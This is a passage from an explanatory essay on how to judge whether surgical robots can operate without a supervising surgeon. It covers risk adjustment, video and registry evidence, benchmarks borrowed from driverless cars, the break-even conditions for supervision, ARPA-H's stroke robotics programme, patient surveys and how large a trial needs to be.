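Even after the same exclusions, one group of patients may be older or sicker than the other. Risk adjustment is a way of allowing for this. A statistician takes a large set of past operations and works out how the chance of a complication depends on such things as age, other illnesses and the state of the diseased organ. The resulting formula gives every new patient an expected risk. Adding up those risks gives the number of complications that an average practitioner would have had with the same patients, and the adjusted rate follows from it:

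adjusted rate = (observed complications / expected complications) × overall rate

Suppose 2% of all patients have a bile leak after gallbladder removal. A surgeon who takes difficult cases has 4 leaks in 100 operations, where the formula predicts 5. A robot that takes easy cases has 2 leaks in 100 operations, where the formula predicts 1.

- Surgeon: (4 / 5) × 2% = 1.6%
- Robot: (2 / 1) × 2% = 4%

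The robot had half as many leaks, yet it did worse than expected with its patients and the surgeon did better. (Numbers this small could easily be luck.)

The formula can adjust only for what was recorded. Wang and colleagues adjusted for each patient's age, sex and other illnesses, the size and type of the tumour, and a score for how awkwardly it sat in the kidney. This score was missing for 181 of the 569 patients whose surgeons sent in videos. After adjustment, the more skilled surgeons were still more likely to clamp the kidney's blood supply for over 30 minutes, which is undesirable. Wang and colleagues suggest that the best surgeons get the hardest cases. If so, the adjustment missed some of the difficulty and made the best surgeons look worse than they were.

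Comparing a robot's results with surgeons' results would favour the robot if staff chose which patients it operated on. They will notice details that aren't in the database, such as how clearly the ducts show on the screen, and will probably send the doubtful cases to a surgeon. Assigning patients at random avoids this. Where that isn't possible, two surgeons who don't know whether the robot or a surgeon will operate could grade the difficulty of each case beforehand.

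### Registries, videos and bench tests

A registry is the natural source for rare outcomes such as death because it covers many operations, including those of surgeons who would never volunteer for a study. But it shows little of what happened during the operation. Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* that such results show that surgeons differ, but not how. The surgeon's written report doesn't fill the gap, because the surgeon dictates it afterwards and it tends to be what they call "sanitized".

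Recordings reveal far more errors, most of which would presumably never appear in a registry. Mascagni and colleagues report that researchers who reviewed recordings from the OR Black Box, which records the whole operating room, counted a median of 20 errors per operation. *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology* describes a similar finding by Curtis and colleagues, who examined 175 unedited videos of a keyhole operation on the rectum. They argue that near misses are common, under-reported and more important than surgeons assume, since patients whose operations contained more errors also had more complications soon afterwards.

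Under-reporting makes surgeons look better than they are. If reviewers count every slip on the robot's video but researchers take surgeons' errors from written reports, the robot could appear worse even if it makes fewer mistakes. Using the same method for both avoids this problem. Surgeons' performance also has to be measured rather than inferred from the written standard of care, which they often don't meet. Before clipping anything, a surgeon removing a gallbladder is supposed to clear away tissue until it is certain which structures lead into the gallbladder, a check called the critical view of safety. Video audits cited by Mascagni and colleagues found that surgeons achieved it correctly in 9% to 16% of operations. A robot that achieved it half the time would do far better than those surgeons, though it would still fall well short of the guideline.

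Counting specific errors on video seems to work better than rating general skill. *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes* (Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues, 2026) examined 164 robot-assisted operations on the stomach, liver, pancreas and nearby organs. Experts rated short video segments with GEARS, a standard scale for robotic skill that runs from 5 to 25. The ratings did not predict complications, although longer operations had more of them. But the scores hardly varied (mean 19.9, standard deviation 0.86), so the study had little chance of finding a link. Hard cases also take longer and go wrong more often regardless of the surgeon, and GEARS does not adjust for difficulty.

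Surgeons are also poor at predicting how a particular patient will do. In a test described by the American College of Surgeons, surgeons watched 25 videos and predicted which patients would have complications. They were right 47.3% of the time, about as often as a coin flip. This is consistent with the findings of Birkmeyer and colleagues, who used one video per surgeon to predict the average result over many patients. A rating may help predict a surgeon's long-run record but be almost useless for predicting the outcome of a single operation.

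Reviewing video by hand is slow, so researchers are trying to automate it. Healthcare in Europe reports on Frame-to-Outcome, a 2026 system for prostate surgery. It identifies the surgeon's individual movements while they try to spare the nerves needed for sexual function, and uses those movements to predict how the patient will do. The field is still immature. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastrointestinal Surgery* reviewed 37 studies of automated skill assessment and training, of which only about five used real operations and three tested their system on external or multi-centre data. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that a score may reflect the equipment, the camera angle or the patient's build as well as skill. This is a serious problem when comparing a robot with surgeons, because the two may use different instruments and cameras. A program trained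 on human surgeons might also give a robot a lower score for unusual but harmless movements.

Bench tests avoid most of these difficulties. The robot and the surgeons can repeatedly do exactly the same task on the same model, without any need to adjust for patient risk. But the test may leave out whatever causes the harm. Way and colleagues, in a 2003 analysis cited by Mascagni and colleagues, attributed 97% of 252 bile duct injuries to a visual illusion that led the surgeon to mistake one duct for another, and only 3% to poor technical skill. A robot could beat every surgeon at peg transfer, which involves no ducts, and still be worse at avoiding the most important injury.

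Surgeons may also perform differently when they know somebody is watching. A surgeon who expects colleagues to review the video may take more care, ask for help sooner or let the trainee do less. Recording doesn't change how a robot operates, but its engineers may set it up more carefully for a test than a hospital would on a busy morning. Researchers can reduce both effects by recording every operation for months, then choosing at random which to review. In the Michigan studies, the surgeons picked their own videos. Birkmeyer and colleagues asked for a representative one, but few surgeons would choose to submit their worst.

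The results also depend on which surgeons agree to take part. UTMB notes that the 20 weight-loss surgeons were volunteers, and Birkmeyer told Reames that persuading surgeons to participate was the hardest part of the study, because having colleagues rate your operations is threatening. In the kidney study, 14 surgeons volunteered from a network of more than 150 urologists, not all of whom do the operation. Reviewers gave the top mark in 40% of their ratings and the bottom mark in under 2%, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection may have raised the scores. Some trials require surgeons to demonstrate their skill first. To join COLOR III, a trial comparing two operations for rectal cancer, surgeons had to submit unedited videos and reach a minimum score.

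Measuring only surgeons who volunteer can change whether a robot appears better than the average surgeon. Suppose that one surgeon in ten volunteers, that volunteers make serious errors in 1% of operations and that everyone else makes them in 2%. If all of them do the same number of operations, the true average is 1.9%. A robot with a 1.5% error rate would beat that average but fail if it were compared only with the volunteers. The study could also overestimate the average error rate if weaker surgeons joined to get feedback, so researchers should compare the volunteers' registry results with those of the surgeons who declined.

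### How researchers built a benchmark for driverless cars

Researchers who study driverless cars have already faced most of these problems. To compare Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers, they need a human crash rate. Dividing all the crashes in police records by all the miles driven would give a misleading rate, because the taxis operate only in certain cities and on certain roads, and drivers don't report every crash to the police.

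*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues (2024) compared 7.1 million driverless miles with human benchmarks, correcting for vehicle type, road type and under-reporting. The driverless cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes per mile and 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a study by Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) that used insurance claims, matched human drivers to the driverless taxis by zip code, and also found substantial reductions. Police records and insurance claims miss different crashes, so the agreement between the two studies is reassuring.

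Correcting for under-reporting can reverse a comparison between humans and machines. Suppose police records show 2 human crashes per million miles, and a driverless car has 3, all of which its operator reports. The car looks worse, but if a survey shows that people report only half of their crashes, the human rate is 4 and the car looks better. A company that wants its machine to compare well therefore has a reason to prefer a large correction, so the evidence for the correction should come from someone else.

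Researchers also have choices to make about location. Cruise, a rival of Waymo, compared its first million driverless miles with 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises that benchmark because it was unclear how the researchers had decided which crashes happened inside the area. They were highly confident in their crash rate for a small part of the city, but used a higher human rate for the whole city, which makes the driverless cars look safer.

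The driving researchers also accounted for equipment. In a later insurance comparison, over 25.3 million miles in four cities, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving new cars with modern driver-assistance systems. The surgical equivalent would be to compare a robot both with surgeons in general and with surgeons who have the best instruments available.

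Some of the measures and records used to compare drivers have no ready equivalent in surgery. A mile on a given type of road is a fairly standard unit, whereas two gallbladder removals can differ enormously in difficulty. Police and insurers record crashes independently of the driver, but the surgeon who performs an operation supplies much of its record. Researchers could calculate Waymo's crash rate only because the company publishes its mileage, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* notes that such studies are limited to operators that publish theirs. The manufacturer of a surgical robot would have to publish how many operations its robot started, including those a surgeon had to finish.

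## Choosing the standard the robot must meet

The decision to stop supervising a surgical robot should be based on comparing the robot alone with the same robot under supervision. Suppose surgeons make a serious error in 4% of the operations they perform, a robot working alone makes a serious error in 3%, and the manufacturer therefore proposes removing the supervising surgeon. The robot would perform the operation with or without that surgeon, so the proposal would only remove the check on its work.

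A hospital must decide whether to let the robot do the task and, separately, whether to have a surgeon watch. Three of the four standards it could reasonably choose mainly concern the first decision.

### Four possible standards

The obvious standard is the average surgeon's rate of serious errors. If a robot with a lower rate took over an operation everywhere, fewer patients would be harmed in total, and a rule that prevented this would be hard to defend. But surgeons differ widely, as the weight-loss surgeons in Michigan did, so a robot that matched the average would help the patients of the weakest surgeons and hurt the patients of the best.

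A stricter hospital could require the robot to match the best surgeons, because a software fault could repeat in every hospital that uses the robot, whereas a weak surgeon harms only their own patients. People who know surgery well also seem to want the best for themselves. Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, recalls needing major surgery after decades as a surgeon and choosing somebody who had done the operation many times. Most patients can't do that. If the best surgeons make serious errors in 1% of operations, the robot in 3% and the local surgeon in 6%, a hospital that waits for a robot with a 1% error rate leaves its patients with the local surgeon's 6%. Some of the surgeons with the best records will also have been lucky, so the standard may be lower than the error rate any surgeon can sustain.

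That suggests comparing the robot with the surgeon this patient would otherwise have on the day of the operation. A sensible patient would ask for this comparison. *Will your next surgeon be a robot?*, a 2025 review in *Science Robotics*, notes that surgical outcomes depend on the surgeon's availability, skill and day-to-day performance. In *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (Wu, Varnado and colleagues, 2026), one patient talked about being fifth or sixth on a surgeon's list and not wanting a doctor who had already operated on that many people.

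An individual surgeon's error rate is hard to measure. A surgeon who does 20 operations a year with a true serious error rate of 5% has a 36% chance of making no serious errors in a given year. This standard would also allow the worst robots into the hospitals with the worst surgeons, which could remove any pressure on those hospitals to improve.

The last candidate is the same robot under supervision. Only the supervision changes, so the comparison directly measures what the patient would lose or gain if the surgeon stopped supervising. Its weakness is that it assumes a surgeon is available. It could also require a surgeon to supervise an excellent robot for years to prevent one injury in 10,000 operations, while other patients wait for that surgeon.

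### When watching prevents more harm than it causes

The result depends on three quantities. Let r be the robot's serious error rate when it works alone. Let c be the catch rate, the share of those errors that the surgeon corrects before they cause harm. Let f be the harm that mistaken interventions add, as a share of all operations. For example, a surgeon might stop a robot that was about to cut correctly, take over in a hurry and injure the bile duct.

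- Harm without supervision: r
- Harm with supervision: r(1 − c) + f
- Harm that stepping back adds: r − [r(1 − c) + f] = rc − f

Stepping back adds no harm only if rc is at most f, meaning that the surgeon prevents no more harm than they cause. This condition does not include the average surgeon's error rate.

Suppose the surgeon supervising the earlier robot (r = 3%) catches half of its serious errors (c = 50%), and mistaken interventions harm 0.3% of patients. In 1,000 operations, the robot makes 30 serious errors. The surgeon catches 15, the other 15 cause harm, and mistaken interventions harm 3 more patients.

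| Who does the task | Patients seriously harmed per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Surgeon | 40 |
| Robot, unsupervised | 30 |
| Robot, with a surgeon watching | 18 |

If the surgeon stopped supervising, harm would rise from 1.8% to 3%, even though the robot alone does clearly better than the average surgeon. A manufacturer who compared only the robot alone with the average surgeon (30 against 40) would be accurate but would leave out the best option, the supervised robot. With this supervisor, the break-even error rate is f/c = 0.3% / 50% = 0.6%, so the robot's serious error rate would have to fall to a fifth of its current level before supervision stopped reducing harm.

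The break-even rate depends heavily on the supervisor:

| Catch rate | f = 0.1% | f = 0.3% | f = 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 0.11% | 0.33% | 0.67% |

With a catch rate of 10%, the 3% robot already breaks even, so a hospital could pass the test by supervising badly. If a distracted surgeon catches one error in ten, the right response may be to improve the supervision rather than remove it. The comparison should therefore use the best supervision the hospital could realistically keep up, and researchers have to measure its catch rate instead of assuming one.

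A surgeon who moves from watching to being on call still catches some errors. Suppose the share caught falls from 50% to 20%, and harm from mistaken interventions falls from 0.3% to 0.1%. Total harm is then 3% × 0.8 + 0.1% = 2.5%, compared with 1.8% under continuous watching and 3% with no supervision.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula counts every serious error as equally bad. If the surgeon catches most bile leaks but few cut bile ducts, c looks better than it should, so the hospital needs to do the calculation separately for each kind of injury or weight the injuries by severity. The formula also assumes that r stays the same after the surgeon leaves. But r could change even with the same software, because the staff might get careless or the hospital might start sending the robot harder cases.

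Averages can mislead here too. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 patients have easy anatomy, where the robot's serious error rate is 0.4%, and 100 have difficult anatomy, where it is 26.4%. The overall rate is still 3%. If c and f are 50% and 0.3% in both groups, then:

- Easy anatomy: 0.4% × 50% − 0.3% = −0.1%, or about 1 patient fewer harmed among 900
- Difficult anatomy: 26.4% × 50% − 0.3% = 12.9%, or about 13 patients more harmed among 100

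Supervision slightly harms nine patients in ten but prevents a great deal of harm to the tenth. If someone could reliably tell the two groups apart before surgery, the surgeon would not need to supervise most of these operations. Sorting patients this way is much more promising than waiting for the robot's overall error rate to fall from 3% to 0.6%, which is why the exclusions in the robot's operating conditions matter so much.

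### Evidence that a second opinion can do harm

Research on diagnosis suggests that even a competent surgeon could do more harm than good by supervising. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive a condition of the same form for doctors who receive a second opinion from an AI system. When the AI is more accurate than the doctor, and the doctor never rejects a diagnosis on which both agree, the two together are more accurate than the AI alone only if the doctor's correct overrides outnumber the mistaken ones.

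They applied this to data from seven studies. In each, doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one.

| Diagnosis | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
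| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

On the knee scans, the doctors corrected about two thirds of the AI's errors but still made the results worse, because they wrongly overruled it even more often. A high catch rate is not enough if f, the rate of wrong overrides, is also high.

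The table also suggests that the human average may be relevant. In all four studies where the AI was more accurate than the doctors, it did better alone than with them. In the three where it was less accurate, the doctors and the AI did best together. Beating the average human might therefore be a rough sign that supervision has stopped helping, even though it isn't part of the condition.

I would not put it more strongly than that for surgery, and neither do the data.

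Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI. A doctor reading a scan forms an independent opinion first and can freely overrule the AI. A surgeon, however, has to spot a robot's error while the instrument is moving, and may hesitate to take over. Both c and f could easily be lower in the operating room.

The wider evidence is similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. A later reanalysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, points out that most of these experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether they had been right. The combinations did somewhat better in studies that gave this feedback. A surgeon who supervises the same robot every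 week would get plenty of feedback of this kind.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) reach a related result with a mathematical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, the AI must outperform the human before it is best left alone, unless the two rely on largely the same information. The surgeon and the robot may well do so in keyhole surgery, where both can be looking through the same camera.

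### The value of the surgeon's time

So far the calculation leaves out what else the surgeon could do with the time. If stepping back lets the surgeon treat other people, the harm this prevents should be counted too. If v is that harm per robotic operation, in the same units as f and c, stepping back reduces total harm when rc − f is less than v, and the break-even error rate becomes (f + v)/c.

In the main example, supervision prevents 12 serious injuries per 1,000 operations. If each operation takes an hour to watch, supervision prevents one injury for every 83 hours of a surgeon's time. A surgeon who could prevent more harm in that time elsewhere, perhaps by shortening a waiting list for cancer operations, would do more good there. If v were 0.5%, the break-even rate would rise from 0.6% to 1.6%.

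Freed time counts only if the surgeon can use it to treat other patients, however. A robot that just clips and cuts the cystic duct would free the surgeon for a few minutes in the middle of an operation, which is not long enough to treat anyone else. A hospital might also use the saving to employ fewer surgeons, in which case v could be close to zero. Even if the total harm falls, the patients who bear the extra risk are not the ones who benefit, so they are entitled to know about the trade before they agree to it.

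### Where no surgeon is available

The case for an unsupervised robot is strongest where nobody is available to supervise it. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds high-risk medical research for the US government, has based a programme on this argument. The programme concerns strokes in which a clot blocks a large blood vessel in the brain. Specialists treat these strokes with thrombectomy, threading a thin tube through the blood vessels to the brain and pulling the clot out.

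According to ARPA-H's *Autonomous Interventions and Robotics*, only 12% of the 335,000 eligible Americans get a thrombectomy each year, which leaves about 295,000 without one. The agency blames a shortage of trained surgeons, and more than half of Americans live over an hour from a hospital that can do the procedure. ARPA-H also estimates that every 10 minutes of delay adds 39 days of disability. If the effect is proportional, an hour's journey adds about 234 days.

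The AIR programme requires a robot that does nearly all of the procedure by itself. ARPA-H's *AIR Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* allows a person to open the blood vessel at the start and close it at the end. The robot must do everything in between, including steering the guidewire, without relying on a specialist surgeon. The rules make an exception for emergencies. If the robot tears a vessel and might need to block it to stop the bleeding, it can ask for human input, as long as it makes the request clear to the staff in the room. Those staff may never have treated a torn brain artery, so a specialist would be most useful in such an emergency.

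ARPA-H announced awards to seven teams in August 2026, worth up to $175.3 million over five years. Four teams are building robots for thrombectomy:

- Siemens Healthineers is adapting commercial components and X-ray imaging, with software that learns to navigate partly by trial and error. Its award is worth up to $31.1 million, according to Hodson (2026), in *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Funding to Develop Remote Endovascular Robotics*.
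- Philips is developing a tube that it steers with fluid pressure, and software that learns by imitation. IO+'s *Philips wins up to $33.7M US grant for robotic stroke care* (2026) gives the value in its title.
- Magnendo, a company that grew out of MIT, uses a magnet outside the body to steer a guidewire. It can receive up to $32 million, according to MedTech Innovator's *Magnendo Awarded Up to $32M by ARPA-H* (2026).
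- The University of California, San Diego, is making a soft robot that grows through the blood vessels from its tip.

A fifth team, at the software company Kitware, will build a simulator to test all four. Teams at Stanford and Berkeley are working on tiny robots that move untethered or crawl through the body.

In a town with no specialist, the robot should be compared with delayed treatment or none. Suppose that 45 in 100 patients end up seriously disabled if a specialist treats them at once, 50 if an unsupervised robot does, and 60 if an ambulance first takes them to another city. The robot is then the right choice only in a hospital with no specialist on duty, although it performs equally well in hospitals that have one.

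Where no specialist is nearby, one in another city could steer or supervise the robot over a network. ARPA-H requires its teams to demonstrate remote control before autonomy. Where this works, the unsupervised robot has to outperform the supervised one. But remote supervision does not relieve a national shortage of specialists, because each operation still takes up one specialist's time.

It will be years before anyone can make these comparisons with real numbers. After 24 months, the teams must show some autonomous ability in a laboratory or biological model, and after 60 months they must carry out complete autonomous procedures in realistic models, animals or human cadavers. None of these tests involves living patients, so even a team that meets every target will not have shown how they fare.

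### Whether to start early and improve

A further argument for accepting an imperfect robot comes from self-driving cars. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the policy institute RAND, uses a model to compare early and late introduction. In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, improve with experience to about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect in 2040, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined.

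The surgical version would be to let robots work alone once they are slightly better than surgeons, so that they improve sooner. If surgeons err in 4% of operations, a robot that errs 10% less often errs in 3.6%. With the same supervisor as before, the robot would harm 2.1% of patients, compared with 3.6% if it worked alone, so removing the supervisor would injure 15 more patients per 1,000 at first. The faster improvement would have to benefit later patients enough to make up for those injuries.

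They probably would not, because a robot can learn just as well while a surgeon watches. It may even learn faster, since each intervention marks a moment when something may have gone wrong. The argument for cars depends on getting many more of them on the road, and requiring trained safety drivers limits how many there can be. In surgery, the same argument applies only where a shortage of supervisors limits the number of operations, and it then becomes a version of the access argument.

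Even for cars, Kalra did not think the numbers were enough to choose a standard, because a backlash after one bad crash could stop the whole industry. Kalra put the right standard "somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse ran a self-driving company at the time and says this had no influence on the work.

### Who answers for an unsupervised robot

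Some surgeons would object that no error rate, however low, can justify letting the surgeon stop supervising. When an operation goes wrong, somebody has to explain what happened, put it right if possible and accept the consequences, and a robot can't do any of that. Jacobs argues that patients must know who is accountable before they agree to an operation, and worries that a driverless car has no driver responsible for anyone's safety. Congdon concludes in *AI in the OR* (2026) that the surgeon in the room should probably have the final say, and quotes a surgeon who says that responsibility ultimately falls on surgeons.

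Somebody must be answerable for the operation, as the objection says, but that person doesn't have to watch it. A hospital answers for its laboratory's blood tests although no doctor watches each sample being analysed. A senior surgeon may answer for a trainee's operation after deciding that the trainee could do it alone. For a robot, one named person could answer for the decision to use it on a particular patient, the hospital for its maintenance and staffing, and the manufacturer for its design. Recordings would let them explain an injury afterwards. How the law would divide the blame is a separate matter.

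Watching the robot doesn't guarantee that the surgeon can answer for its errors either. A surgeon who has half a second to notice an error and stop the robot has very little control over the result, and it would be unfair to hold them responsible just for being there. Responsibility should go to people who had the power to prevent the harm, and for a fast error that is more likely to be whoever approved the robot for the case.

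This reply doesn't answer the whole objection, because a patient may simply want a human being to make the decisions that could leave them disabled, even if that makes the surgery somewhat less safe. Nobody can show that this preference is mistaken by citing an error rate. But it is a reason to let patients refuse an unsupervised robot, not to deny one to patients who would accept it.

### What patients and surgeons say they want

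Wu and colleagues interviewed 50 surgical patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee in 2025. Of these, 56% were highly willing to have an operation in which a robot did some of the work by itself, but only 14% were highly willing if the robot controlled decisions that could cause a disability. All 50 expected the surgeon to be physically present, so the 56% is evidence of support only for supervised robots. That figure may also be too high, because the interviewers began by describing some of the benefits.

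*Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery* (Shen, 2025) reports a larger survey with a similar result. The 1,221 American adults surveyed were less favourable to fully autonomous surgery than to robots that depend on a surgeon. Shen surveyed them online in October 2020, before most people had used a capable AI system, so public opinion may have changed since.

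Surgeons may have become less interested in surgical automation. Arboit, Schneider and colleagues surveyed 496 doctors and medical students in 2021 and 148 in 2024 for *Surgeons’ Awareness, Expectations, and Involvement with Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Average interest fell from 3.75 to 3.35 on a six-point scale, and the risk respondents mentioned most often in 2024 was reduced human involvement. But the researchers recruited the first group through a webinar on AI and surgery and the second at a general surgical conference, so the first group may already have been more interested. Nearly all respondents were willing to use AI in their work, and 58% in 2024 preferred a more accurate tool for classifying tumours to a less accurate one that explained its answers.

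General questions like these leave out what a patient would need to know to choose. A more informative question would be whether people would accept 30 serious injuries per 1,000 operations instead of 18 in return for treatment close to home. Some might accept that. One patient whom Wu and colleagues interviewed had travelled four hours to the hospital and liked the idea that a robot could make the same surgery available in a small town.

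## How many cases are needed

Suppose a hospital lets surgeons stop watching a robot once its serious error rate is below 0.4%, or one operation in 250. The robot then completes 100 supervised operations without a serious error. This doesn't establish that its error rate is below 0.4%, because a robot with a true error rate of 2% would have a 13% chance of producing the same record.

### What an error-free run can show

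If a robot makes a serious error in a share p of operations, its chance of getting through n operations without one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%. With any higher error rate, the clean record would be an even less likely piece of luck. Solving for p gives:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule of three, which Hanley had published in 1983. If an adverse event has not occurred in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. This approximation works well for more than about 30 cases.

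| Operations without a serious error | 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 38% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 750 | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

SRT-H's eight successes in eight attempts are therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost a third. Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder removals, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations.

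An upper bound on the error rate depends on the number of operations as well as on how well they went, so it's a poor way to compare a robot with surgeons. A robot with no errors in 100 operations has an upper bound of 3%, while surgeons with 10 errors in 1,000 operations have one of 1.7%. The robot's bound is higher because it has done fewer operations, so it isn't necessarily worse. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparing treatments with the rule of three can give incoherent results.

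The 0.4% limit is roughly the rate at which surgeons injure a bile duct during planned keyhole gallbladder removals, according to the review *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*. That figure includes minor injuries, and major ones occur in about 0.1% of planned operations. Other studies give very different rates, depending on the patients and on which injuries the researchers count. *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy* lists a rate of 0.09% among 572,223 British patients, counting only injuries that needed reconstruction. It also lists a rate of 3.28% among 183 New Zealand patients who had already had stones cleared from the main bile duct. A robot would need about 3,300 error-free operations to show a rate below 0.09%, and about 90 to show one below 3.28%.

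Requiring 750 operations without a serious error would also reject many good robots. A robot with a true error rate of 0.2%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing. A larger trial that allows a few errors is fairer. With 4,900 operations and a maximum of 12 serious errors, the same robot would have about an 80% chance of passing, while a robot at the 0.4% limit would have less than a 5% chance. The researchers have to fix both numbers in advance. If a developer could keep adding operations until the upper bound on the error rate fell below 0.4%, too many bad robots would eventually pass.

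### Superiority and non-inferiority

An upper bound on the error rate is enough if the hospital has a fixed limit. If it wants to know whether patients do worse when the surgeon stops supervising, it needs to compare two groups. In the most direct trial, the robot clips and cuts the cystic duct in every patient. Researchers randomly assign half of the patients to a surgeon who watches continuously and the other half to one who is on call. They count the serious errors in each group that nobody corrected in time.

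In a superiority test, the researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups' error rates, and conclude that the on-call group did better only if the whole interval is on the side of fewer errors for that group. The hospital doesn't need a result this strong, since it would be content if patients did about as well without continuous supervision.

No trial can prove that two error rates are identical, so the researchers test whether the on-call group is non-inferior, meaning not unacceptably worse. They choose a margin, the largest increase in errors they would accept, and the group passes if the whole confidence interval for the increase is below it. With a margin of 0.2 percentage points, an interval from 0.1 points fewer errors to 0.15 points more would pass. An interval from 0.05 to 0.18 points more would also pass, even though it would show that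 stepping back increases errors. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) notes that a new drug can likewise meet the non-inferiority standard and still be demonstrably inferior.

When the error rate is 0.4%, a margin of 0.2 percentage points allows up to 50% more errors, or 200 more injured patients in every 100,000. There is no official template for justifying such a margin for a surgical robot. The FDA's guidance covers whether drugs work and explicitly excludes comparisons of safety. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) also concerns medicines but does cover safety. It bases the margin on the increase in risk that would be clinically acceptable, and recommends consulting experts or patient representatives, especially where evidence is sparse.

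The draft also rules out two reasons for widening the margin. If a trial of feasible size can't exclude a difference that matters, the researchers should say so rather than choose a wider margin that they can achieve. They also may not widen the margin at the planning stage because they expect the new treatment to have other advantages. By the same rule, a hospital couldn't use the surgeon's freed time to justify extra bile duct injuries until it had shown that the time went to other patients.

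Sloppy research makes a non-inferiority trial easier to pass. Suppose the true injury rates are 0.4% with a surgeon watching and 0.6% with one on call, but poor follow-up misses half of the injuries in each group. The recorded rates would be 0.2% and 0.3%, so the difference would shrink from 0.2 percentage points to 0.1. In a superiority trial, the same sloppiness would make it harder to show that the new approach is better.

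### A worked example

Suppose the rate of uncorrected serious errors is really 0.4% in both groups and the margin is 0.2 percentage points. The researchers accept a 2.5% chance of passing a robot that is worse by the full margin (one-sided significance), and they want an 80% chance of passing one that is no worse (power). The standard formula for the number of patients in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (margin − true difference)²

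The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 2.5% significance and 80% power. Here p₁ and p₂ are both 0.004 and the true difference is zero:

n = 7.85 × (2 × 0.004 × 0.996) / 0.002² ≈ 15,600

The trial therefore needs about 31,200 patients in all. Each group would have about 63 serious errors, and the on-call group would pass if it had at most about nine more errors than the other group. The 31,200 is more than forty times the 750 needed for an error-free run, partly because the researchers have to estimate two error rates and partly because the trial allows some errors.

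The answer depends heavily on the margin. Halving it to 0.1 points would quadruple the number to about 62,500 per group. The true difference matters just as much:

| True error rate with the surgeon on call | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 6,100 |
| 0.4% | 15,600 |
| 0.5% | 70,300 |

A developer who optimistically assumed a rate of 0.3% might enrol 6,100 patients per group and then have a poor chance of passing if the true rate were 0.4%.

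Even these numbers may be too low for the cystic duct task. The 0.4% rate is for the whole gallbladder removal and includes cases in which the surgeon mistook one duct for another. This robot starts after the surgeon has identified the ducts. If the rate for this task alone were 0.1% and the margin were still half the rate, the trial would need about 62,700 patients per group.

Research on surgeon-steered robots shows that small studies can miss rare injuries. Several hospitals had reported that removing the gallbladder with such a robot was as safe as ordinary keyhole surgery. For *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2023), Kalata, Thumma and colleagues then examined the records of 1,026,088 patients covered by Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people. Bile duct injuries that needed surgical repair followed 0.7% of the robotic operations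 and 0.2% of the ordinary keyhole ones. At a true rate of 0.7%, a hospital still has a 25% chance of seeing no such injury in 200 operations.

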